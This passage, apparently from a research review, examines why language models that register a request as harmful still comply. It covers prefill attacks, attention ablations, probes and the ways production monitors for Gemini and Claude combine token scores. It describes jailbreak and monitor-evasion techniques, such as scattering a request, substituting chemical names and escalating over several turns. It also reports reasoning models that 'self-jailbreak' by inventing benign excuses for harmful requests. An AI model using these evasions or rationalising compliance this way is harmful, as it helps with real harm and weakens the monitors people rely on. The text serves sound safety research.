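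This is the largest effect in the paper, but it may be the least informative about harm. The refusing states come from a model midway through writing a refusal, so they presumably encode the words of an apology as well as any judgement about the request, and a model pushed into that state can be expected to apologise.

The same addition raised the refusal rate for harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. If it simply made the model write an apology, it should have done so for both kinds of request. Something about the harmful requests still makes the model more likely to refuse. The obvious candidate is the harm signal in the prompt, which later tokens can access through attention.

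**Cutting attention to the prefill.** When a model generates a token, each attention step gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. In the first nine steps of generation, Kwon set the weights on the prefill's tokens to zero and increased the others so that the total stayed at 1. The prefill receives only about 8% of the attention on average, so the control removed the same share from other tokens in the prompt.

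Harmful content fell from 51% of answers to 18%, compared with 50% in the control. Making the cut later in the answer or halving the weights instead of removing them had almost no effect. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 4%. The result also held on Phi-3-mini, where refusals rose from 1% to 25%.

The cut cannot affect the first word after the prefill, because the model computes that word from the prefill's own last token. The experiment therefore tests how the prefill continues to influence the answer, not how that influence begins. Harmful content fell by 33 percentage points while refusals rose by only 21, which suggests that some answers became incoherent without turning into refusals.

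### The same cut in a base model

There are two ways to explain why refusals return when the model's attention to the prefill is cut. One is *active suppression*, in which the prefill triggers something that weakens the harm signal or prevents it from leading to refusal, and the cut stops this interference. The other is *passive continuation*, in which the model continues the prefill as it would any other text, and a refusal is unlikely to follow an agreeable opening. Refusals then return because the cut removes the influence of that opening.

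Kwon separates the two by repeating the cut in the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has had no safety training. This model depends on the prefill in the same way, which would not be expected if the prefill worked by suppressing a safety mechanism. The cut reduced harmful content from 64% of answers to 25%, while the control left it at 64% and a later cut left it at 61%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the cut reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control.

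The dependence on the prefill comes from ordinary text continuation, and safety training mainly affects what the model does once that dependence is broken. The chat model then sometimes refuses, whereas the base model just gives a worse answer. This is the most important result in the paper because it weighs against the natural view that the model tries to refuse and is held back.

Kwon gave the chat model harmful requests and began the model's answer with an agreement to write a poem. The model almost never refused, and it produced no harmful instructions. When the opening didn't agree to anything, the model still refused 7% of the time or less. So an opening doesn't have to sound agreeable to prevent a refusal. It may be enough that the answer has already started as something other than a refusal.

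A model's tendency to continue the text it is given can also make it safer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) started the answers of Llama 2 and Gemma base models, which had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal. The models were then likely to continue safely. This is not a reason to think that the opening words suppressed a wish to be harmful.

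### How untrained the base model is

The control's assumption that the base model has no refusal mechanism is not quite right. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Removing the refusal direction from one of the base models, a small model from an earlier Qwen generation, stopped most of its refusals. Arditi and colleagues had already reported, in an appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), that harmful requests activate the refusal direction in base models about as they do in chat models.

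Base models may refuse requests partly because of their training data. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues pointed out that the Qwen2 base models' training text included instruction data and material written by earlier Qwen models. A base model can learn to refuse from such text without separate safety training. This doesn't explain every refusal, since the first LLaMA model, trained on text from before ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests.

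The base model in Kwon's control may thus have had a weak refusal mechanism for the prefill to suppress. If so, cutting attention to the prefill should have released some refusals there too. Kwon has a measurement that bears on this. For each early token, it compares the probability that the cut takes away from the compliant continuation with the probability that refusal words gain:

concentration = (gain in probability of refusal words) / (loss in probability of the compliant continuation)

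In the chat model, the compliant continuation lost 5.6 percentage points of probability and refusal words gained about 1.3, a concentration of 0.24. In the base model, the concentration was 0.03, so almost none of the lost probability went to refusal words. The cut barely released any refusal mechanism the base model may have, so the objection does not rule out the passive explanation.

The same figures show the small safety-specific effect that remains. Kwon describes the chat model as sending about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal as the base model, but this compares shares rather than absolute gains. In the base model, the compliant continuation lost 17 points and refusal words received a 0.03 share of that, which implies a gain of about half a point. The chat model's gain was between two and three times as large, and both gains were small. Kwon also acknowledges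 that the measure can't show whether refusal in the chat model had been suppressed and then recovered, or was just the most likely alternative once compliance became less likely.

A more direct test of the passive explanation would make the same cut while a model answers harmless requests with an agreeable opening. If the model is only continuing the prefill, those answers should lose continuity about as often as the harmful ones.

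### Where safety training adds refusal

If the harm signal isn't being suppressed, there must be another reason why such a strong signal has so little effect after a few forced words. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible one in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They compared 18 base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with their chat versions. Probes could already detect harm in the base models. Further training did not systematically make the probes more accurate, but it did change how much the layers pushed towards refusal.

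Weng and colleagues measure that push by converting the hidden state into next-token predictions before and after each part of a layer, and recording how far the balance shifts from words of compliance to words of refusal. They subtract the average shift for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. This difference grew in all 18 pairs for the layers' small neural networks. It also moved towards the end of the model, with the last quarter of the layers supplying a median of 23% of the positive shift in the base models and 64% in the chat versions.

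Most of these measurements come from the position just before the first word of the answer. Weng and colleagues studied six Qwen models that can reason before they answer, and found the strong push towards refusal at that position whether or not reasoning was switched on. The measure is based on words that typically open a refusal, so it would naturally be highest where such words are due. Even so, the result suggests that a prefilled model still recognises the harm and pushes towards a refusal where its answer should begin, but the push has no effect there because the attacker has already written the first words. A few words later the model has a different prediction to make, and a refusal is no longer the obvious choice.

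This account combines two studies, and Weng and colleagues did not test it with a prefill. If it is right, the attacker overcomes the refusal at the start by controlling the text. Refusal and continuation begin to compete inside the model only at the next word, when continuation already has most of the advantage.

### The case for a contest

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a contest between the model's tendency to continue a text and its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The researchers studied a related attack, which also exploits the tendency to continue, in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Each attention step consists of many parallel units called *heads*, and the researchers switched off individual heads that mattered to the attack. Switching off some of them (continuation heads)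 made the attack succeed less often, while switching off others (safety heads) made it succeed more often.

Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. In Llama 2, the attack worked on 16% of AdvBench requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the attack arises from competition between the model's tendency to continue text and the defences it acquired in safety training.

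These results show that some parts of the model favour refusal, others favour continuation, and the output depends on the balance between them. The passive account also predicts this, since a model that continues text must have parts that do so. The two accounts differ on whether the attack weakens the parts that favour refusal, and changing the strength of heads from outside can't settle that.

Chua and colleagues hypothesise that some successful attacks push the hidden states into regions where the refusal direction is suppressed, whether or not the harm signal is present. That may be true of other jailbreaks, but Kwon's base-model results make it unnecessary to assume suppression for the prefill.

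The safety heads also don't do the same job in both models. Deng and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' method of asking the model whether a request is harmful. Switching off the safety heads in Llama 2 cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89% to 51.5%, so the heads help that model recognise harm. In Qwen2.5, switching them off made no difference, and amplifying them fivefold lowered the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, probably because the amplified heads made the model produce words of refusal instead of answering the question. "Safety lost to continuation" could therefore mean a loss of recognition in Llama 2 and a loss of refusal in Qwen2.5.

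Kwon switched off each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B, one at a time, and the refusal rate on plain harmful requests never fell. This result may differ from the safety-head findings only because of how close the model is to the threshold between refusing and answering. A plain harmful request leaves a wide margin in favour of refusal, so the model still refuses with any one head switched off. An attack that works on only some requests leaves many of them near that threshold, where a single head can change the outcome.

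### Stronger harm signals and weaker prefills

The same idea explains why the full-strength prefill is a poor test of whether harm still matters. Suppose that a model refuses when the harm signal is stronger than the pull of the text it has to continue, and that three requests produce signals of strength 5, 7 and 9. The model refuses all three if the pull is 3 and answers all three if it is 12. Its behaviour reflects the differences in signal strength only when the pull is in between. At 8, for example, it refuses the third request and answers the other two.

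Kwon created this intermediate case by prefilling a less committal opening. With it, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The refused requests tended to have higher harm scores, with an AUC of 0.63 at the layer used in most of the other experiments and 0.72 at the best layer. The prefill can't have caused this difference, because the scores were taken before it.

The length of the request and the number of alarming words predicted almost nothing (AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54), and correcting for them did not weaken the link. But the evidence is thin. With groups of 41 and 29, the AUC of 0.63 has an approximate margin of error of 0.13, so the interval just includes chance (0.50). The 0.72 figure is the highest result from many layers, so it is probably too high. Kwon calls the evidence moderate and notes that topic, severity and formality could also explain the link.

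If the link is real, recognition is a matter of degree, and a stronger harm signal makes refusal more likely when the influences towards answering are weak enough. The harm signal is clearly not the only influence on refusal. A probe trained directly to predict refusals from the model's hidden states reached an AUC of about 0.85, and the direction separating refused from answered requests was almost at a right angle to the harm direction (a cosine of 0.06). Most of what decided these cases was therefore something other than the harmfulness that the harm probe measured.

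Results on tool use also fit the idea of a moving threshold. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares harmful requests made in ordinary conversation with requests made to a model that can use software tools. The models keep substantial information about harm in both settings, but the threshold at which that information leads to refusal is different when a tool is involved. Much of the change appears as soon as the tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

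### How well "overpowered" fits

The prefilled models are overpowered in the sense defined in the first section, because they represent the request as harmful but a tendency to continue the text determines the output. Kwon uses the word in this descriptive sense and says it leaves open whether anything actively suppresses refusal.

The ordinary meaning of the word also suggests that the harm signal worked against the prefill but was too weak to prevent the answer. Some of the evidence supports this. Harm scores partly predicted refusals under the weaker prefill, and both the refusing state and the attention cut restored refusals far more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The signal evidently keeps some influence after the answer has begun. But the base-model control suggests that the prefill would affect the text in much the same way without an opposing signal, so "bypassed"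 would be a better word for most of the effect.

The contest between the prefill and refusal also looks weaker in a larger model. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5, the prefill left 24% of refusals in place. Cutting attention to the prefill removed the harmful content, which stood at 23% in the control, but refusals stayed at about 20%. If the prefill had been suppressing a refusal, the refusal should have returned here too, since this model resists the attack better than the small ones do.

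Failures in which nobody has written part of the answer are a better place to look for a harm signal that is present in the model but doesn't produce a refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studies models that fail to refuse harmful requests in languages with little training data. Harmful and harmless requests remained separable along a harm direction, although the scores sometimes weakened or shifted. Adding or removing that direction changed how often the models refused. The paper concludes that most of these failures occur because the models represent the harm but don't act on it. Where the scores weakened, a model may have failed to refuse partly because it registered less harm and partly because what it did register had too little effect.

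## Harm in the answer itself, token by token

Most of the readings so far score the request, but harm is harder to locate in the answer. Suppose a model does write the message meant to trick an aunt into giving up her bank password. One of its sentences might be "Please confirm your details before Friday", which a real bank could send. Neither the sentence nor any word in it is harmful on its own. The harm comes from the message as a whole and from what the user plans to do with it.

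Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, ran into this problem when they tried to mark the harmful words in 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They compared how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it, and they also asked a capable model to point out the harmful words. Neither method gave sensible labels. They settled on a rule in which a language model judges each sentence, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words were labelled harmful. The sentence figure, which means the labelling model found nothing harmful in more than half of the sentences, is more informative than the word figure, which depends heavily on the rule because words like "of" never count as harmful.

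A harm score at a single token is hard to interpret. The hidden state at "Friday" can draw on everything before it, including the request. A high score there may mean the model has combined the request with the message so far, but it may also reflect the topic of bank fraud or the urgent tone of the last few words.

The score can also be a forecast. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to read an answer as it is generated and predict the verdict on the complete text. After reading 18% of the answer on average, the model had an F1 score above 0.95, averaged over harmful and harmless answers. But it also reads the prompt, so part of its early verdict probably comes from there. In the full dataset, labeling every answer to a harmful prompt harmful, and every other answer harmless, would be right about 79% of the time.

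### Safety training and the first few words

In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests, then ran chat models and their base models over these answers. At each token, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using the KL divergence:

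D = Σ p(v) × ln [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the chat model gives 90% to "I" and 10% to "Sure", while the base model gives 10% and 90%. The divergence is about 1.76. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities.

The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B diverged most from models with no safety training over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. After that, they predicted much the same words. As the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. The comparison covers everything that chat training changed, so some of the early difference may come from how a chat model opens any answer.

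Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to training. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that begins harmfully and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so training almost never penalises it for one. They propose training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

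All of this concerns what the model writes. At the four-hundredth token, a model could represent that its answer is harmful and still predict the same next word as its base model.

### A marker in the middle of an answer

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, looked for harm in the hidden states further into the answer. They compared the hidden state at the last token of the answer so far with the hidden state at a token of the *assistant marker*, which they inserted after pausing the answer. This marker is the sequence of tokens that the chat template normally places just before the model's turn.

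In Llama 3.1 8B, the states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt. As the answer grew longer, they became more mixed at the last generated token but separated more clearly at the inserted marker. This comparison relies on plots that reduce thousands of numbers to two, which can hide a separation that a probe would find. But probes trained on the full hidden states, sampled every 25 tokens over the first 500, also did better at the marker. They were more than 99.5% accurate there across model families including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, and consistently less accurate at the last generated token. Inserting a plain line break worked much less well than inserting part of the marker.

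The marker can also make a model refuse partway through an answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and used it to generate long harmful answers. They gave other models the first part of such an answer as a prefill and checked whether they refused soon afterwards. The table shows the percentage of requests that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused, or that a detector stopped, after a prefill of 500 tokens. The columns are four collections of harmful requests.

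| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chat model | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Trained to refuse mid-answer | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Asked whether its answer was harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| Marker inserted, model continues | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Marker inserted, probe decides | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

The second row is the remedy Qi and colleagues proposed. It helps, but less as the prefill gets longer. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2025, refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests after a prefill of only 100 tokens. Inserting the marker brought its refusal rate back to at least 90% on all four collections, with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The probe stayed close to 100% at that length in the nine open models tested, although its training data covered only the first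 500 tokens.

These results fit Qi and colleagues' account better than the name "any-depth" suggests. After the marker, the next token is again the first token of an answer, which is where safety training taught the model to refuse. Refusal is still shallow, but the results newly show that the information needed for it remains available thousands of tokens into the answer.

The probe's near-perfect scores should be read with some caution, because it may partly be recognising one model's style. According to the paper's appendix, the probe's harmful training examples came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless ones came from two public collections. The prefill test used answers from the same source. Style also becomes easier to recognise as an answer gets longer.

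Another test makes it unlikely that style explains everything. Zhang and colleagues used jailbreak prompts that led the models to write harmful answers themselves, and checked the marker with a probe every 25 tokens. On 50 AdvBench requests, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 76.5% to 2.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 95.0% to 5.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On Gemma, the probe wrongly stopped only 0.4% of answers to harmless XSTest prompts. But the harmful request was still in the context, so the probe may have been responding to the request as well as the answer. Pairing harmful requests with harmless answers, and harmless requests with harmful ones, would separate the effect of the request from that of the answer.

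Zhao and colleagues had found that harm scores for requests survive fine-tuning, and the readings at the marker mostly do too. The model trained to refuse mid-answer did so 90% of the time when it was 100 tokens into a harmful answer, but only 10% of the time after 50 steps of ordinary instruction training. The probe still stopped more than 99% of such answers after 1,000 steps. After training on harmful answers, it stopped about 90% on Gemma 2 and nearly all on Llama 2. But one of the jailbreaks got past the Gemma 2 probe 2% of the time before any retraining and 42% of the time after 200 steps of ordinary instruction training.

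### Standing recognition or a fresh judgement

Zhang and colleagues think that the model recognises the harm throughout its answer and that the marker only makes this recognition readable. But the marker also returns the model to the point where it normally decides whether to refuse, so the model may then make a judgement it had not made before.

The marker itself contains no information about the conversation, so its hidden state has to get everything about the harm from earlier positions, in a single pass through the layers. The model must therefore have stored the relevant information in an accessible form, which supports standing recognition. But a model can store pieces of information without combining them, as the hidden-word case in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed.

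A tracing experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some support to the idea that the model makes a fresh judgement at the inserted marker. In one example on Gemma 2, features linked to refusal were almost inactive while the model continued a harmful answer, then became strongly active at the marker. This suggests that the move towards refusal began there. But refusal features are not harm features, so the model may have represented the harm earlier. Another limitation is that the tool used to identify the features was trained on the base model.

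The question in the table's third row also matters here. Asking Gemma directly whether its answer was harmful stopped more answers than the marker did when the model continued on its own. But the model may have worked out its reply only when asked, as with the question that Zhao and colleagues appended to their requests. The marker may work like a weaker version of asking directly.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested more directly how added text affects a harm reading, although they studied requests instead of answers. They added a short passage after each request, read the hidden state at the end of the passage, and tested each probe on a dataset it was not trained on. If the added text only gives the model a place to gather what it already represents, an unrelated sentence should help about as much as an instruction to classify the request. The table shows the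 change in AUC, in hundredths, compared with adding nothing.

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

On Llama, only the instructions to classify helped, which suggests that they prompted the model to judge the request. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", even though they don't refer to harm. Preparing to sort the request seems to be enough to make malicious and harmless requests more distinct. But the gains were small, so most of the signal was readable without any prompting. Gemma also improved somewhat with the unrelated fact, and Qwen, whose scores were already near the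 maximum, barely changed. David and Fomin, who work at the security company Zenity, don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

The evidence favours a mixture of the two views. The ingredients of a harm judgement are present throughout the answer, but the model seems to assemble much of the judgement, and certainly the refusal that follows, only when something prompts it to. A model four hundred tokens into a harmful answer may therefore continue because it has not yet formed a judgement, rather than because it is ignoring one. Removing the harm direction from the answer's hidden states before inserting the marker would be a direct test. The harm reading at the marker should collapse if the marker only collects an existing assessment, but mostly survive if the model works out the harm again from the meaning of the words.

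A model can fail to refuse even when the probe clearly detects harm at the marker. In a small DeepSeek model trained to reason before answering, inserting the marker was much less effective at restoring refusals, although the probe still flagged nearly every harmful answer there.

### From token scores to one verdict

A probe that scores every token still needs a rule for combining those scores into one verdict on the answer. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 100-token answer score 0.95 and the other 90 score 0.05. The mean is (10 × 0.95 + 90 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.14, so the answer counts as harmless at a threshold of 0.5, but it counts as harmful if the rule is to take the maximum, which is 0.95. The table adds two other rules and compares this answer with one in which a single stray token scores 0.95.

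| Rule | Ten consecutive high tokens | One high token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best average over ten consecutive tokens | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Highest value of a moving average | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The moving average here gives half its weight to the newest token and half to the previous average. The mean misses a short harmful passage, while the maximum can flag an answer as harmful because of a single word. Li and colleagues instead stop the answer once a chosen number of its tokens have been classified as harmful.

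A weighted sum lets the probe learn which tokens matter. If each high-scoring token in the first answer gets nine times the weight of a low-scoring one, the ten high-scoring tokens account for half the total weight and the overall score is 0.50. But if the answer has 990 low-scoring tokens instead of 90, the overall score falls to about 0.13, although the harmful passage is the same.

Google DeepMind encountered this dilution when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one label per prompt. The probes scored prompts rather than answers, but combining token scores poses the same problem in both cases. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones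 in which a harmful request came before, after or among whole codebases.

| Probe and rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Weighted sum over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The first two rows use the same method to train the linear probe but differ in how they combine its scores and where they set the threshold. Under one rule the model appears to register almost none of the attacks, and under the other, a moving average, nearly all of them. The moving average also produces false alarms, and it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues chose the rule in the last row for their further experiments, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses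 in Gemini.

Anthropic's probes read the prompt together with the answer as it appears. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, so if two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 0.5.

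Their solution is to give each token a weight in the training loss:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, positive for harmful and negative for harmless. The sum runs over the positions in the exchange, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ set to 1, as in the paper, a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe is therefore barely penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, even if the exchange later turns harmful, but it is heavily penalized for a confident false alarm. The averaging keeps one odd token from deciding the outcome. Removing the weighting or the averaging let more attacks through, and so did using fewer layers.

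In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score combined the scores from both, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe. Over a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues treat a low score early in a harmful answer as correct as long as the text is still harmless, whereas Li and colleagues train their monitor to anticipate what comes next. Neither score directly measures whether the model itself registers the output as harmful. The labels for Anthropic's probe came from another classifier, so the probe learned to find that classifier's distinctions in Claude's hidden states. But two text-based classifiers made mistakes that resembled each other's more than the probe's. This suggests that the hidden states contain information those classifiers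 miss, though the probe might also err differently just because it is linear and therefore much simpler.

### Harm that no single reading contains

However a monitor combines its scores, it can miss harm if it reads only part of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, or have the model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Scattered requests often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it put the pieces together. An answer with replaced names, however, may look harmless without the prompt. Classifiers that checked prompts and answers separately had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries, compared with 2 in 226,000 for one that read them together. The second rate is about half the first, although two failures are too few for a precise comparison.

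Harm can also build up over a conversation. Kramár and colleagues generated conversations that begin innocently and become openly malicious after several turns. Their chosen probe missed 26% of these, compared with 9% of short attacks made in a single prompt. Even so, the later turns contain the harm, and a hidden state there can depend on all the earlier text.

A model cannot register harm that appears only when separate conversations are combined, unless the software supplies the earlier conversations as text. Suppose a man wants to follow a former partner. In one conversation he asks when a local running club meets, in another which paths in the park are unlit, and in a third how to silence a phone's camera. Each question has many innocent uses, and each answer is harmless by itself. Without the earlier text, the hidden states in one conversation cannot reflect the others. A perfect probe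 should therefore score all three as harmless, and the model has not failed to recognise anything it was shown. Only someone who can compare the conversations, such as the company that runs the model, could notice the plan.

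## Reasoning models that notice harm and then comply

A *reasoning model* writes out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. If the model writes that a request is harmful, that sentence can influence the rest of the reasoning and the answer, and so can any sentence in which it explains the harm away.

A reasoning model can name a harm in its chain of thought and still comply. *Self-Guard* (2026) searched chains of thought for words such as "harmful" and "illegal" and compared how often they appeared with how often the models refused. With a safety reminder in the prompt, the words appeared almost every time, but the models refused much less often, especially under attack. However, a word search is a crude test of whether a model recognized harm, because it would also count "this isn't illegal".

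### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the same gap in hidden states. They trained a probe on the last layer at the final token before the answer, which belongs to the marker that closes the reasoning. The refused examples were AdvBench requests whose answers contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" in the first 32 tokens. The answered examples were harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe's output is the *refusal score*:

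refusal score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe's score is the sigmoid of w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and w and b are learned in training. If w·h + b is 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is −2, the score is 0.12. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples.

The researchers then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that do badly on safety tests, the probe's score for harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off, and fell abruptly at the last few tokens. Yin and colleagues call this fall the *refusal cliff*. The plateau before it was about as high as in safer models of the same family. The researchers studied the cliff most closely in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on reasoning from its much larger R1. Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking,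 which refuse more reliably, showed little or no cliff.

When the researchers cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing marker early, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often. Something in the later reasoning may therefore favour complying. But a short chain of thought is also more like an ordinary chat, the format in which the original models learned to refuse.

Yin and colleagues traced the fall to a small number of attention heads that lower the refusal score at the closing marker. Switching off the 3% of heads with the strongest effect reduced harmful answers to below 10%, which is causal evidence that those heads help the models comply. However, Yin and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't harmful as a refusal. They also warn that switching off many heads can make the text incoherent, so some of the improvement may come from incoherent answers.

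### What a refusal score can show

Yin and colleagues infer from the plateau that the models recognise the harm, and from the cliff that something then suppresses refusal. Their probe can't easily support both conclusions. All its refused examples were harmful requests from AdvBench, and all its answered examples were harmless prompts from another collection, so it could have learned to detect harm, refusal or AdvBench's style.

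If the score measures harm, the plateau shows that the model recognised it, but the cliff suggests that this recognition then faded. If the score measures refusal, the cliff is unsurprising because the model is about to comply, and the plateau shows only a tendency to refuse. That tendency usually depends on recognising harm, but not always, since Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the harmless question about detecting a weapon. The score would support both conclusions only if it measured harm during the reasoning and refusal at the end. This is possible, because harm and refusal are easiest to read at different positions, but it needs separate evidence. In addition, the researchers trained the probe only at the final position, so the plateau comes from tokens unlike any in the probe's training data.

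The most useful examples to add would be harmful requests that the models answer. With those, researchers could train separate probes for harm and refusal. If the harm reading stayed high across the cliff while the refusal reading fell, the paper's account would be right. The nearest existing evidence comes from the small DeepSeek reasoning model in the previous section, where a probe at the inserted assistant marker kept detecting harm even when the model didn't refuse. This favours the view that recognition survives, although the probe may have partly responded to a style of writing.

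### Reasons the user never gave

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied the chains of thought of reasoning models that notice harm and then comply. They define self-jailbreaking as a model reasoning its way out of its safety training to help with a malicious request, when the user has not tried to jailbreak or deceive it. When one user asked for a strategy for stealing customers' card details from a shop, the model assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. In other chains of thought, models assumed that the request was hypothetical or for a story, or speculated about legal exceptions.

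The study covered nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned to reason from maths, science or code. One family, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples, in which Yong and Bach found no common self-jailbreaking phrases, such as "maybe the user". On 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, the models' predecessors without this training gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. An answer counted as harmful even if it was mostly unhelpful, as long as it contained one non-trivial detail.

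Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a chain of thought with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, so in some models most harmful answers involved no such excuse. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find these sentences, and its judgements agreed well with their own on 250 examples.

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought also stated that the request was harmful or illegal. This is partly to be expected, because the instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as occurring when the model clearly understands the harm, but the examples support the figure. When asked for help with a website promoting white supremacy, the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 wrote that promoting hate is illegal in many places, then supposed that the user might be curious, writing a story or researching extremism. Its answer called such a site illegal and unethical,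 then gave steps for making one as education or satire. The model therefore seems not to have concluded that the request was harmless.

Yong and Bach reduced s1.1's harmful answers from 80.2% to 4.9% by adding 50 randomly chosen examples of safety reasoning to its training. (Yin and colleagues had reduced the two DeepSeek models' harmful answers on JailbreakBench from about 32% to between 3% and 5%, using 700 examples chosen for their large cliffs.) But about 37% of the retrained s1.1's safe answers still followed a chain of thought with a self-jailbreaking sentence, so such a sentence does not make a model comply unless the model is also somewhat disposed to help.

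### Harm readings around an excuse

To study how an excuse changes the hidden states, Yong and Bach built two directions from the answers of Qwen2.5, the chat model s1.1 is based on, to 100 XSTest questions. For the compliance direction, they instructed the model either to help with every request or to refuse every one. For the harmfulness direction, they instructed it to classify every request as unsafe or every one as safe. Because the instructions dictated the classification, the harmfulness direction may encode the answer the model was about to give instead of its own assessment of the request.

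They measured the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 along both directions before and after the self-jailbreaking sentences in 102 cases they had labelled by hand. They then had the model rewrite each sentence until GPT-5 no longer counted it as self-jailbreaking, and measured again.

| Sentence | Change in compliance reading | Change in harm reading |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 | +0.1 |

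Everything before the sentence was the same in both versions, so the sentence caused the shift. It is less clear what the shift means, because a sentence about a student or a story introduces a harmless subject, which can lower a harm reading by itself, as Kwon's fun-fact control showed. A stricter comparison would use sentences that mention a student without excusing anything, such as one saying that a student could get hurt.

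Adding the harmfulness direction after the excuse made s1.1 refuse more often, and stronger additions had a larger effect. In the white-supremacy case, the model then wrote that the user might be planning something illegal and refused. Like similar experiments on prefills, this shows that raising the harm reading can lead to refusal, but not that the lower reading had caused the model to comply.

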